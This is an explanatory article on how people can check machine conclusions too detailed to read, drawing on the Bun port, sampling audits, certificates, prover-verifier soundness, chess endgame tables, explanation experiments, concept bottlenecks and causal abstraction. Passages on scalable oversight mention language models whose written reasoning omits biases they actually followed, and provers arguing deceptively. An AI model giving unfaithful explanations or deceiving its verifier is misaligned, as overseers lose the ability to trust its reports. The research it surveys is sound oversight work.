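# Protocols for exchanging information between people and computers when machine conclusions are too detailed to inspect

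## Background: reading a conclusion and checking it

An exchange protocol is a fixed set of rules for who may send which kind of message and when, and for what each message commits the sender to. For example, a doctor and a laboratory follow one when they exchange request forms and results. Researchers in medicine, software engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) now want protocols that let a person decide whether to accept a computer's conclusion when the detail behind it is more than anyone can read.

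Such a conclusion, together with the detail that led to it, is a *machine diagnosis*. It states what is wrong with, or true of, a particular case, such as a patient, a program, a power plant or another AI system. People reason with a few abstract concepts at a time, but computers don't have this limit, so a machine diagnosis can be correct and still unreadable.

Genetic testing shows the problem on a small scale. Exome sequencing reads the protein-coding parts of a patient's DNA and finds thousands of variants, one of which may be causing the illness. *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* (Ruzicka, Ravel and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagAI, a program that ranks the variants and returns a shortlist. The researchers, several of whom work for SeqOne, which makes DiagAI, ran it on 966 adults with kidney disease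 of unknown cause, 196 of whom had a geneticist's diagnosis for comparison. When the program had the patient's symptoms as well as the DNA, the shortlist held a median of 12 variants and included the known cause in 186 of the 196 cases. The top-ranked variant was the right one in 74%. A clinical scientist can check a list that short, but checking it can't reveal the cause in the ten cases where the program left it out. At best, the scientist notices that nothing on the list fits and returns to the full set of variants.

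DiagAI also illustrates an *abstraction layer*, which summarizes the machine's detail for a person in fewer, broader concepts. The program uses 74 features to score how damaging a variant is. Ruzicka and colleagues grouped the contributions of those features under criteria that geneticists already use, such as the variant's rarity in the general population. A geneticist can then see a few familiar reasons for a score.

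In software, the usual exchange protocol is code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an author submits a change, reviewers comment on particular lines, the author answers or revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. This process depends on reviewers keeping up with authors, which was a more or less fair assumption when people wrote the code.

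### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The port took 11 days. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the new code, with about 64 working at a time, and Sumner supervised them. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

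Suppose that one person set out to read the program at 200 lines an hour:

535,496 lines ÷ 200 lines per hour ≈ 2,677 hours

That is about 67 forty-hour weeks, and it is the low figure because it counts the Zig original. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 5,000 hours to read. At their peak, the models wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take six and a half hours to read.

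The rate of 200 lines an hour comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009), which analysed data on several hundred programs. Individual reviewers who read at that rate or slower found more than half of the defects. That is a good result for a human reviewer, but 2,700 hours of reading could still miss many defects. Applying the rate to Bun is a guess, because a port that follows the original line by line may well be faster to read.

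Sumner read much of the code but did not try to read all of it. Bun already had a test suite that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in, and on one Linux system the suite checked 1,386,826 separate assertions about what Bun should do. Other copies of Claude saw each proposed change without the reasoning behind it and were told to find reasons it was wrong. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

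Nineteen known regressions (things that had worked before and now did not) still got through, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a function call sat inside an assertion. Zig runs such a call in every version of the program, but the kind of Rust assertion that the port used drops it from the version that users receive. Someone comparing the two lines could easily have thought they did the same thing.

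### Four things to do with a conclusion

Sumner's methods mixed activities that give quite different grounds for believing a conclusion. A person can reproduce the conclusion, read its full derivation, test parts of it, or check a certificate.

Reproducing a conclusion means doing the work again and comparing the results. Reproduction is good evidence when the second method is independent of the first, but anyone who has time to reproduce every conclusion has little need of the machine. Sumner estimates, for example, that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

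Reading the full derivation means following every step from the evidence to the conclusion, which takes more work the longer the derivation is. The evidence alone can be hard to navigate, and Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic systems in computational pathology* that pathologists can lose track of where they are in a single gigapixel tissue image. AI agents, programs that plan their own steps and call on other software, record their reasoning as they work. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, judge that these records are usually too long for a person to review.

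Testing parts takes less work. If a share *p* of the parts is faulty and a person checks *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one of those checked is faulty is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies this formula to a proposal that auditors question AI developers about pieces of their work, to see whether anyone responsible understands them. A 99% chance of catching at least one failure takes 17 random audits if a quarter of the pieces would fail, and 90 if one in twenty would.

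A single fault is hard to find by random checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and breaks at least one, checking one requirement at random finds a fault with probability at least 1/*J*. With 100 requirements and one breach, the organiser would need 299 independent random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, more than the 100 needed to check every requirement in order.

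A person can also test the tool instead of the result. Lotz and Wenzel compare this to how laboratory staff validate an analyser against reference standards and then use it without rechecking it each time. The comparison holds for a component with one fixed task, but not for an agent that receives a new task with every call, because nobody has validated the agent's choice of components to combine.

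### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

A *certificate* is evidence that takes far less work to check than the conclusion took to find. For example, someone looking for two smaller numbers that multiply to give 8,051 could try dividing it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication.

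The gap between finding an answer and checking it widens quickly with the size of the problem. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together, where finding the factors is practically impossible but checking them takes a split second. Checking them by the school method of multiplication takes about a million single-digit multiplications. Finding them by trying the primes in order would take more than 10⁹⁹⁵ attempts. Mathematicians know much better methods, but none that is practical at this size.

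The multiplication does not show the checker how the finder got the factors, and it works equally well whether they came from a clever algorithm or a lucky guess. It proves only that 83 and 97 divide 8,051. Proving that they are prime requires a further certificate. Checking therefore requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the result has to satisfy.

Many claims are no easier to check than to make, and *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists several. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is often as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it did. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to learn whether the diet is good for people.

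Claims of absence are hard to check too. If one variant explains a patient's illness, a geneticist can look at that variant. If the claim is that no variant explains it, there is no single variant to look at. In the DiagAI study, 770 of the 966 patients had no genetic diagnosis. Likewise, the claim that a program never corrupts its memory covers every possible input. One crash can refute it, but a million passing tests can't establish it the way a formal proof can.

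Preparation can make a conclusion easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests, such as Bun's test suite, makes code quick to check. Lotz and Wenzel find that agents save researchers the most effort when a criterion for judging the result exists in advance. People's work then shifts to checking the criterion. If the agent wrote the test, for example, someone has to ask whether it tests the right thing.

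### Provers, verifiers and explanations

Theoretical computer science has names for the two parties. The *prover* is the powerful party that makes a claim, and the *verifier* is the weaker party that decides whether to accept it. *Soundness* is the guarantee that the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. *Completeness* is the guarantee that the verifier usually accepts a true claim when the prover is honest. Zhang and colleagues put a number on each:

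- if the claim is false, the probability of acceptance is at most δ, for every strategy of the prover;
- if the claim is true and the prover honest, the probability of acceptance is at least 1 − γ.

A protocol has to report figures for both soundness and completeness, because a verifier can be perfect on one measure and still be useless. It can achieve perfect soundness by rejecting everything or perfect completeness by accepting everything.

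Soundness is much stronger than a good track record because it must hold "whatever the prover does". DiagAI's success rate of 94.9% is an average over 196 patients, and the rate might be different for another hospital's patients. A soundness guarantee applies to each false claim individually, including one that the prover chose and argued for to deceive.

None of this requires the prover to say how it reached its conclusion. Still, most people ask for an explanation when a conclusion surprises them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which describe how the system actually produced the conclusion. An explanation can be either one without being the other. Suppose engineers attach a second component to a diagnostic model and train it on doctors' explanations. It will learn to write explanations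 that doctors find natural, whether or not the diagnostic model used any of those reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one at least makes readers suspicious.

Language models do produce such explanations. Lotz and Wenzel cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models followed social biases that were absent from their written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a person should check an explanation as an argument for the claim, and not rely on it as a history of how the model got there. This seems right for deciding whether a claim is true, since 83 × 97 is 8,051 even if the person who offers the factors looked them up. Faithfulness matters for other purposes, such as predicting where a system will go wrong next or finding out whether it has an undisclosed aim.

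### Supervising systems that know more

Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, relies heavily on human supervision and so faces the same difficulty, which researchers in the field call *scalable oversight*. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of the problem: making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). Under the later definition, the supervisor might never have reached the conclusion, even with unlimited time. In that case they could not reproduce it, and they might not be able to read the derivation either.

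Bodkin and colleagues argue that machines will produce too much for people to oversee long before they produce work that people can't understand. Some researchers at the leading AI companies already describe this problem. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Firmer evidence comes from ordinary software companies. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had set out to double its output with AI and did so in the tenth month. The load on each reviewer also doubled, automated review overtook human review in coverage, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed.

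Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one large software company, and 71% of the 322 who answered the question agreed that their code reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. In effect, they now review an abstraction of the code, with no guarantee that the code matches it.

Researchers disagree about how much a supervisor must understand. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI output without understanding it is "meaningless". Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that oversight becomes an empty procedure without a minimum of understanding, but they do not require anyone to reconstruct the machine's full reasoning. They do insist that reading a rationale falls short of being able to rebuild it when something goes wrong.

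Factoring is a counterexample to the strict view, because a person can have excellent grounds for accepting 83 × 97 without knowing how it was found. But the specification for factoring fits on one line. Nobody has a complete specification for half a million lines of Bun, so someone has to understand the code well enough to notice what the specification doesn't cover and nobody thought to test.

Some remedies change what the computer sends. Designers can fit the output to what the AI researcher Donald Michie called the human window, the range of representations that a person can both remember and work through. They can also put an abstraction layer between the computer and the person, or require the computer to supply a certificate. Other remedies change the rules of exchange. *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024) examines PXP, a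 protocol in which each party tags its messages to show whether it agrees with the other's prediction and explanation, and whether it can revise its own. Under other rules, the two sides trade estimates until they agree, the person challenges selected steps, or two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge.

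## The human window: what a person can remember and work through

A designer needs some account of what people can take in to fit a machine's output to them. Michie proposed one, the human window, in the early 1980s. The phrase appears in the subtitle of his paper *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* (1982), and *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) explains the idea for general readers.

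A computer can find an answer by looking it up, which takes a great deal of memory and hardly any processing, or by following branching possibilities, which takes a great deal of processing and little memory. Michie and Johnston place these methods at opposite ends of a scale. The human window is the narrow band between them where a method needs about as much memory and processing as a person has. Methods outside it require more than a person can remember or work through.

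### A table, a search and a rule of thumb

Michie took examples of all three from chess. Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories had computed the right move for each of the roughly four million positions with king and queen against king and rook. His program worked backwards from each position to the best move that could have led to it, and stored the results in a table. Thompson also wrote Belle, a chess program that searched several million future positions before each move and could beat 499 players out of 500. Chess books, by contrast, give the defender in the queen-against-rook ending a short rule: never separate the king and the rook.

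| Representation | Memory needed | Calculation needed | Reply to "why this move?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's table | About four million positions, each with its move | Almost none | "It's in the table" |
| Belle's search | Little | Several million positions for each move | The whole tree of possibilities |
| Textbook rule | One sentence | A few moves ahead | "The rook needs the king's protection" |

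Michie and Johnston estimate human limits, with errors of perhaps 50%. A person takes in about 30 bits of information a second, makes about 18 mental discriminations a second and holds about seven items in short-term memory. If each entry in Thompson's table takes 40 bits, the table comes to 160 million bits, less than 2% of the ten billion that they allow for a memory at the age of 50, so storage is not the main obstacle. Taking in the entries at 30 bits a second would require about 1,500 hours of study without a lapse, and the student would still have to find the right entry during a game. Searching a million positions for a single move, at 18 a second, would take more than 15 hours.

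Whether a method lies inside the window does not depend on how well it plays. Thompson's table is perfect and Belle was very strong, yet both lie outside the window, while the textbook rule fits inside it despite sometimes being wrong.

### Experts against a perfect table

In 1977 Thompson took his table to a conference in Toronto and invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against it. Every position they faced was a theoretical win, but they failed to win even after many attempts. The table's defence seemed bizarre to them because it repeatedly moved the king and rook apart. The masters wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but neither the program nor Thompson could explain it.

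This was a demonstration with two players, and Michie and Johnston give no scores. It does show that the masters' concepts did not cover the ending. If the masters had supervised such a system and judged its defence by the textbook rule, they would have rejected correct moves as blunders. In prover-verifier terms, their checking would have lacked completeness.

In the 1980s John Roycroft, a British authority on chess endings, studied the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, in which the stronger side may need dozens of moves to force a win. Thompson had already solved this ending, but even with the complete database to consult, Roycroft fell short of mastering it. The database could give him the best move in any position, but no plan connecting one move to the next. Although Roycroft was unusually well qualified, one learner's result cannot establish a limit for everyone.

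Timothy Niblett, one of Michie's doctoral students, investigated whether someone could write a readable strategy that plays as well as the unreadable table. In *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (1982), he calls a strategy correct if it always secures at least the result that the starting position guarantees. A correct strategy may be slow, so this standard is less strict than perfect play. The strategies took the form of "advice", in which a person lists goals and conditions, and the program searches for moves that meet them.

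For king and pawn against king, Niblett built a strategy from layers of simpler ones and proved it correct. For king and rook against king and knight, Niblett computed a complete table and used it to check the advice written for the knight's side. The original advice contained errors, and so did a second version that its author, Ivan Bratko, had written to correct them. Niblett concluded that attempts to write a correct strategy of this kind produced something hard to modify and "conceptually opaque". The table also showed, unexpectedly, that correct play in this ending is hard even for chess masters.

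These results complicate Michie's proposal. Michie and Johnston accept that transparency requires some loss of performance, and they argue that the loss is worthwhile because computers keep getting cheaper. Cheaper hardware can make up for slow or inefficient programs, but it can't correct wrong answers, which the readable advice gave in the rook-and-knight ending. A short, correct strategy may exist despite Niblett's failure, but able people looked for one with the help of a perfect table and did not find it.

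Niblett could benefit from the unreadable table without understanding it, because a program could compare the readable strategy with it position by position. His method suggests that people can reason with the short rule and have the machine list the cases where the rule fails.

### From the chessboard to the control room

Michie and the chess master Danny Kopec applied the argument to industry in a 1983 report for the European Commission on mismatches between machine representations and human concepts. Michie and Johnston make the same case in their book, and their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

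Between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the control room within the first few minutes. James Higgins, a reactor inspector, later told a congressional committee that he had missed an indication of a hydrogen explosion amid everything else. Michie and Johnston quote the presidential commission's finding that "inappropriate operator action" had turned an incident into a serious accident, and that "confusion" had caused this action. They compare the volume of signals to the output of a search program that answers a question by printing its whole search tree.

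Three Mile Island fits the comparison in one respect, because its operators had more data than they could work through and nobody had reduced it to a diagnosis. But no computer had reached a correct diagnosis that they were unable to understand, so the accident is weak evidence about machines whose reasoning people can't follow, though it is good evidence against flooding people with unsorted data. Much of the confusion came from a relief valve that had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the controls had signalled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. A simpler display with the same light would have been well inside the human window and would still have misled them.

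A less famous case in the same book fits the argument better, because people did have to supervise decisions they could not follow. In 1975 the Dutch steel company Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated rolling mill, and output fell. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the controlling programs. They stood back, intervened late and sometimes left the control positions unattended. But the new design also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see what they were rolling, and the case does not show how much each problem contributed.

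Michie and Johnston accept a black box for scheduling jobs, as long as it does what the manager wants. They insist on an open system where a problem is so hard that people and machines have to solve it together, or where lives or the economy depend on the result. One of their examples is a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. It could save lives, but it could not explain its diagnoses, and according to the book doctors used it only under pressure from their superiors.

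### Three grades of machine learning

The human window describes what people can use, but it doesn't give a way to measure whether a particular explanation falls inside it. Michie came closer to a test in 1988, when he divided machine learning into three grades. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets them out as increasingly demanding criteria:

- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
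- **Strong:** the system also states what it has learned in symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** the system also communicates this so well that its user does better than someone who studied only the data.

Versions of the third criterion differ on whose performance has to improve. The 2018 account refers to the joint performance of user and system, while *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires the person's own performance to improve. A novice who copies moves from Thompson's table would raise the joint performance to perfection without learning anything, so only the stricter 2026 version tests understanding.

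Researchers who run such tests use the stricter version. They teach one group with the machine's explanation, let another group study examples alone, and then give both groups new problems without help. The effect of the explanation is the difference in average score:

effect = score after explanation − score after self-study

Ultra-strong learning requires a positive effect, and a negative effect means that the explanation did harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first successful demonstration of it, in 2018. Their participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a program had learned.

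### An explanation that helped and one that harmed

Knowledge written in symbols can still fall outside the human window. Chess experts, for example, had trouble understanding the decision trees that early programs learned for chess endings. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, set out to find where explanations stop helping. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, so players could not rely on experience, and had a program learn rules for winning it.

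A player has a pair when they hold two of the three places needed to win and the third is free. The rule for winning in two moves is short. The player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one. The rule for winning in three moves is longer, because the player first makes exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and then looks for a move that satisfies the two-move rule.

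The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed 58 whose scores on a first test were near the average. They had randomly divided these 58 into two groups of 29. Both groups practised on nine positions and saw the correct answers, and one group also saw explanations in words and pictures. Both then answered 15 questions, five for each length of win.

The explained group did better than the self-study group on two-move wins (*p* = 0.028, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). The explanations made no difference on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the two groups started level, but the explained group got worse after the explanations (*p* = 0.005). The researchers think these players learned part of the long rule and then misapplied it.

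They account for the pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. The first concerns learning. They treat a learner as someone searching through all the rules of a given length that could be built from the available concepts. With *m* templates for a clause, *p* basic concepts, at most *j* conditions in a clause and *n* clauses, the number of possible rules is

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

In the island game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 rules, four allow about a million, and the seven clauses of the three-move rule allow about 34 billion.

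The second limit is that applying a rule should take less mental work than solving the problem from first principles. The researchers estimate this work by counting the symbols a person has to process. Finding one legal move takes 34 units by their count. The rule for winning in one move amounts to "make the move that wins", which saves no work, so it is not surprising that the rule did not help.

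The theory fits the results partly because the researchers estimated the first limit from the same experiment. They asked some players to describe their strategies in writing, and judged from the answers that the online participants could manage about two clauses and a group of university students about four. A proper test would set these limits first, then use them to predict the results of a new experiment. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The student sample in the island game was too small to support a conclusion, with nine people analysed and only two of them in the self-study group.

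### Teaching people to find faults

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that is closer to real diagnosis. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty component and had to choose the first test to make. A good test splits the possible faults into equal groups. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from seven yields 0.54 bits. The researchers then checked whether participants could use the same strategy to find blockages in water pipes and to search an ordered list.

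One program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into plain English. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 62 received these explanations, 42 received short ones written by experts, and 40 studied alone. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies.

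Among the 56 people who had done well on the first question, the short expert explanations did help with the circuits, by about one standard deviation over self-study, but the machine-written ones still did not. This subgroup analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Newer models may explain better, but a high rating from another model would not show that they do.

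### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In these experiments the machine taught beginners something that experts already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach the world's best chess players something new. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess without human games and played far better than any person. The researchers extracted concepts from its internal workings and found positions that illustrated each one.

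The Lichess chess site article *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* identifies the pupils as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They attempted a set of positions, studied examples with AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted more positions, and all four improved. The journal version, by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), calls the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

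The study had no untaught group, so it can't show how much the four grandmasters would have improved from practice alone. If each had been equally likely to improve or decline by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The result is encouraging, but it does not meet Michie's third criterion, which requires a comparison with people who had only the data. Even his second criterion requires concepts to be stated in symbols, and AlphaZero's were not. The grandmasters learned from puzzles and their solutions, which may be an effective way to pass on a skill but gives the learner no general claim to check.

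### Can people widen the window?

The number of items a person can hold in mind at once may be more or less fixed, but training changes how much each item contains. Michie and Johnston write, "People's mental structures cannot be changed, so we must change the machines'." Their own book contains evidence against the first half of that sentence. It describes people who are exceptionally good at mental arithmetic but no faster than anyone else at the basic operations. Their skill lies in quickly finding a plan that makes the arithmetic easy.

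A good concept can have the same effect. In the island game, the idea of a pair made the two-move rule short enough to learn. Without it, a player would have to consider each possible reply. The researchers supplied this concept to their program and explained it to both groups of players, so every player began with a wider window than the rules alone would have given. Much mathematical notation works the same way.

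Paper, screens and databases extend what people can store and retrieve, but judging a conclusion also takes concepts for thinking about it. With Thompson's table on a screen, anyone can play the ending perfectly without remembering anything. The same person still can't tell whether a strange move is brilliant or the result of a corrupted entry. Michie and Johnston recall Socrates' complaint, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that a reader who questions a written text gets the same words back every time.

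The experiments suggest people's windows differ a good deal. The estimated limit was two clauses for people recruited online and four for students. In one of the earlier trials, the amount of information overwhelmed pupils at a German middle school. In the circuit study, only people who started well seemed to benefit from the short expert explanations. None of these comparisons is strong evidence alone, because they involve small samples or subgroups, but they are consistent with one another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* likewise predicts that different scientists will need different explanations of the same discovery.

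A format simple enough for everyone would therefore leave out detail that some readers could use, and a fuller one could do the same harm as the three-move rule. Designers can break a long rule into named parts, each small enough to learn separately, as structured induction does. They can also let the recipient reply, as in PXP, which grew out of Michie's work, so that the sender does not have to guess in advance how much the recipient can remember and work through.

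## Abstraction layers: replacing detail with fewer, larger concepts

An abstraction layer helps a person check a machine's conclusion only if the person can understand it and it accurately describes what the machine does. Work on chess in the 1980s showed that experts and a learning program could build a readable layer together. Research on neural networks has since concentrated on whether such layers are accurate, a property that is hard even to define.

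### A chess ending in nine small trees

Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, studied a chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. There are 209,718 legal positions with White to move, and the task is to say whether White can win.

A program called ID3 could learn this from examples. It produced a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict. Shapiro used it to build 50 trees directly from basic features of the position. All 50 were correct for every position, and they averaged 95.6 nodes (questions and verdicts together). In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie describes an 83-node tree of this kind as "an end-game theory for Martians".

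In Shapiro's alternative, *structured induction*, a chess master first lists what they would need to know to judge a position. If a programmer can write a short test for an item on the list, the item becomes a basic question. Otherwise it becomes a separate problem, which the master breaks down in the same way. ID3 then works from the bottom up, learning a small tree for each problem from the master's examples. Each finished tree serves as a single question in the tree above.

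The result was nine trees on four levels, none with more than seven questions. The top tree asks five:

| Question, in order | Verdict if yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White capture the rook safely? | Won | 21,391 |
| Is there a simple delay to promoting the pawn? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
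| Does Black have a good delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| (No to all five) | Won | 108,434 |

In a skewer, the rook checks the king, which has to step aside and expose the piece behind it. "Delayed skewer" and "simple delay" are names for trees on the level below. A reader can stop at the top level unless they doubt one of the names, in which case they can open the tree it refers to.

The hierarchy has 108 nodes, no fewer than the trees it replaced, and the single trees used about 15% fewer computing resources to run. Its advantage is that nobody has to think about more than seven questions at a time, which keeps each tree within the human window.

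Shapiro also estimated how much the master's breakdown contributed. White wins 62% of the positions, so someone who knows only that figure is uncertain about each verdict by

−(0.62 log₂ 0.62 + 0.38 log₂ 0.38) ≈ 0.96 bits

The hierarchy removes all of this uncertainty, and ID3 needed only 61 examples to learn it. With the same 61 examples but no hierarchy, ID3 produced trees that were right 72% of the time and removed 0.15 bits of uncertainty on average. Shapiro credits the remaining 0.81 bits, or 84%, to the structure. He warns that part of the difference may come from ID3, which had to process many more features at once without the hierarchy.

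After four weeks' work the hierarchy misjudged 1,918 positions, and six more weeks reduced the errors to 15. Until then, all verdicts had come from human experts. Shapiro then obtained a complete table of the ending, used it to identify the last 15 errors, and corrected them in under two hours. Comparing the readable hierarchy with the unreadable table also exposed a mistake in the table. Its design assumed that White could always avoid stalemate by promoting the pawn to a rook instead of a queen, but this fails in one position.

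This result is better than Niblett's, whose attempts at readable chess advice kept turning out wrong or opaque. But Niblett wanted a strategy for playing, while Shapiro's trees only identify who wins. The evidence that people can read the trees is thin. Shapiro and the masters judged them readable after building them, and Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned the system felt it understood the ending better than they did. Neither Shapiro nor Michie reports a comparison with people who studied only examples, which Michie's third criterion requires.

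Ivan Bratko, who had written some of the advice that Niblett tested, applied a related idea to heart disease with Igor Mozetič and Nada Lavrač. Their system, KARDIO, described in a 1989 book, began with a simplified model of the heart's electrical activity. They ran the model for every combination of rhythm disorders it allowed and obtained a table linking 2,419 disorders to 140,966 descriptions of electrocardiograms (ECGs). Learning programs then compressed the table into rules short enough to read.

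The table was exhaustive, so a program could check the rules against every entry, as in chess. But the table came from the model, not from patients, so even a perfect match would show only that the rules agreed with the model. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the rules of the game determine who has won.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Shapiro's basic questions had fixed meanings because programmers wrote them. A neural network learns its own internal quantities, and nobody names them. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models, which force a network to reach its answer through concepts that people have chosen. The model has two stages:

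concept scores = g(image), answer = f(concept scores)

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is the severity of the arthritis. A doctor can read the concept scores, correct one that is plainly wrong, and see how the answer changes.

This design guarantees that the image affects the answer only through the scores, but a score can still carry information beyond the concept it is named after. A yes-or-no concept holds at most one bit of information. A score between 0.00 and 1.00 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can hold up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. Ten such scores can therefore carry up to about 67 bits, compared with at most ten bits for the ten yes-or-no concepts they are named after.

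A network trained to get the final answer right may use the spare capacity in its scores to carry other information. Suppose patients at one hospital tend to have worse arthritis. The first stage could score a narrowed joint 0.91 when the image comes from that hospital and 0.93 when it comes from elsewhere, and the second stage could learn to use the difference. A doctor would read both scores as "narrowed" and not realize that the hospital had affected the diagnosis.

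Researchers call this *leakage*. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with handwritten digits. They used only two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, which should be useless for classifying any other digit. The second stage still classified the other digits as odd or even better than chance, because the scores contained some information about their shapes.

Engineers can stop the leakage by passing on only "yes" or "no" for each concept, but this also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as doubt about a faint bone spur. They can instead train the second stage on doctors' own concept labels, so that it never learns to use the hidden code. Both remedies are likely to reduce accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something the answer depends on, which is also when a network gains most from leakage.

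### Testing a description by swapping parts

Naming a score or a group of neurons makes a claim about what that part does. *Causal abstraction* tests the claim by changing the part and comparing the effect with what the simpler description predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with a network that does basic arithmetic.

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, x + y + z, and a researcher claims that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The researcher has to say which part of the network holds S. The test then has four steps:

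1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). S should be 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity of the part aligned with S, which should now represent 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that part with the recorded activity.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*. If the output stays at 6, the network does not use that part to compute the sum, whatever information the part contains. This test has an advantage over probing, an older method that checks only whether a researcher can read a quantity from the network's activity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* points out that a probe can succeed on a part that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

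An output of 12 doesn't establish that the part holds x + y, because the other two sums would give the same output. If the part held y + z, the swap would insert 11, and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. If it held x + z, the swap would insert 10, and the output would be 10 + 2 = 12. Each number in the second input is three more than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds six. A second input of (4, 7, 20) distinguishes the three possibilities, because the predicted outputs are 14 for x + y, 26 for x + z and 28 for y + z.

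Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the share in which the network's output matches the prediction. This share is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general requirement:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the detailed system, H is the simple description and i is a change to L. The function ω gives the corresponding change to H, and τ translates the state of L into the concepts of H. A person can apply i to L, run it and translate the result with τ, or apply ω(i) to H and run that. The two routes must give the same answer for every change that ω covers. If they do, H correctly predicts what would happen under those changes, as well as what does happen without them.

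In the simplest version, each concept has its own group of neurons. One example contains two neurons that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. It takes both neurons to represent "the same", so the translation treats them as one concept and checks whether x₁ and x₂ are equal.

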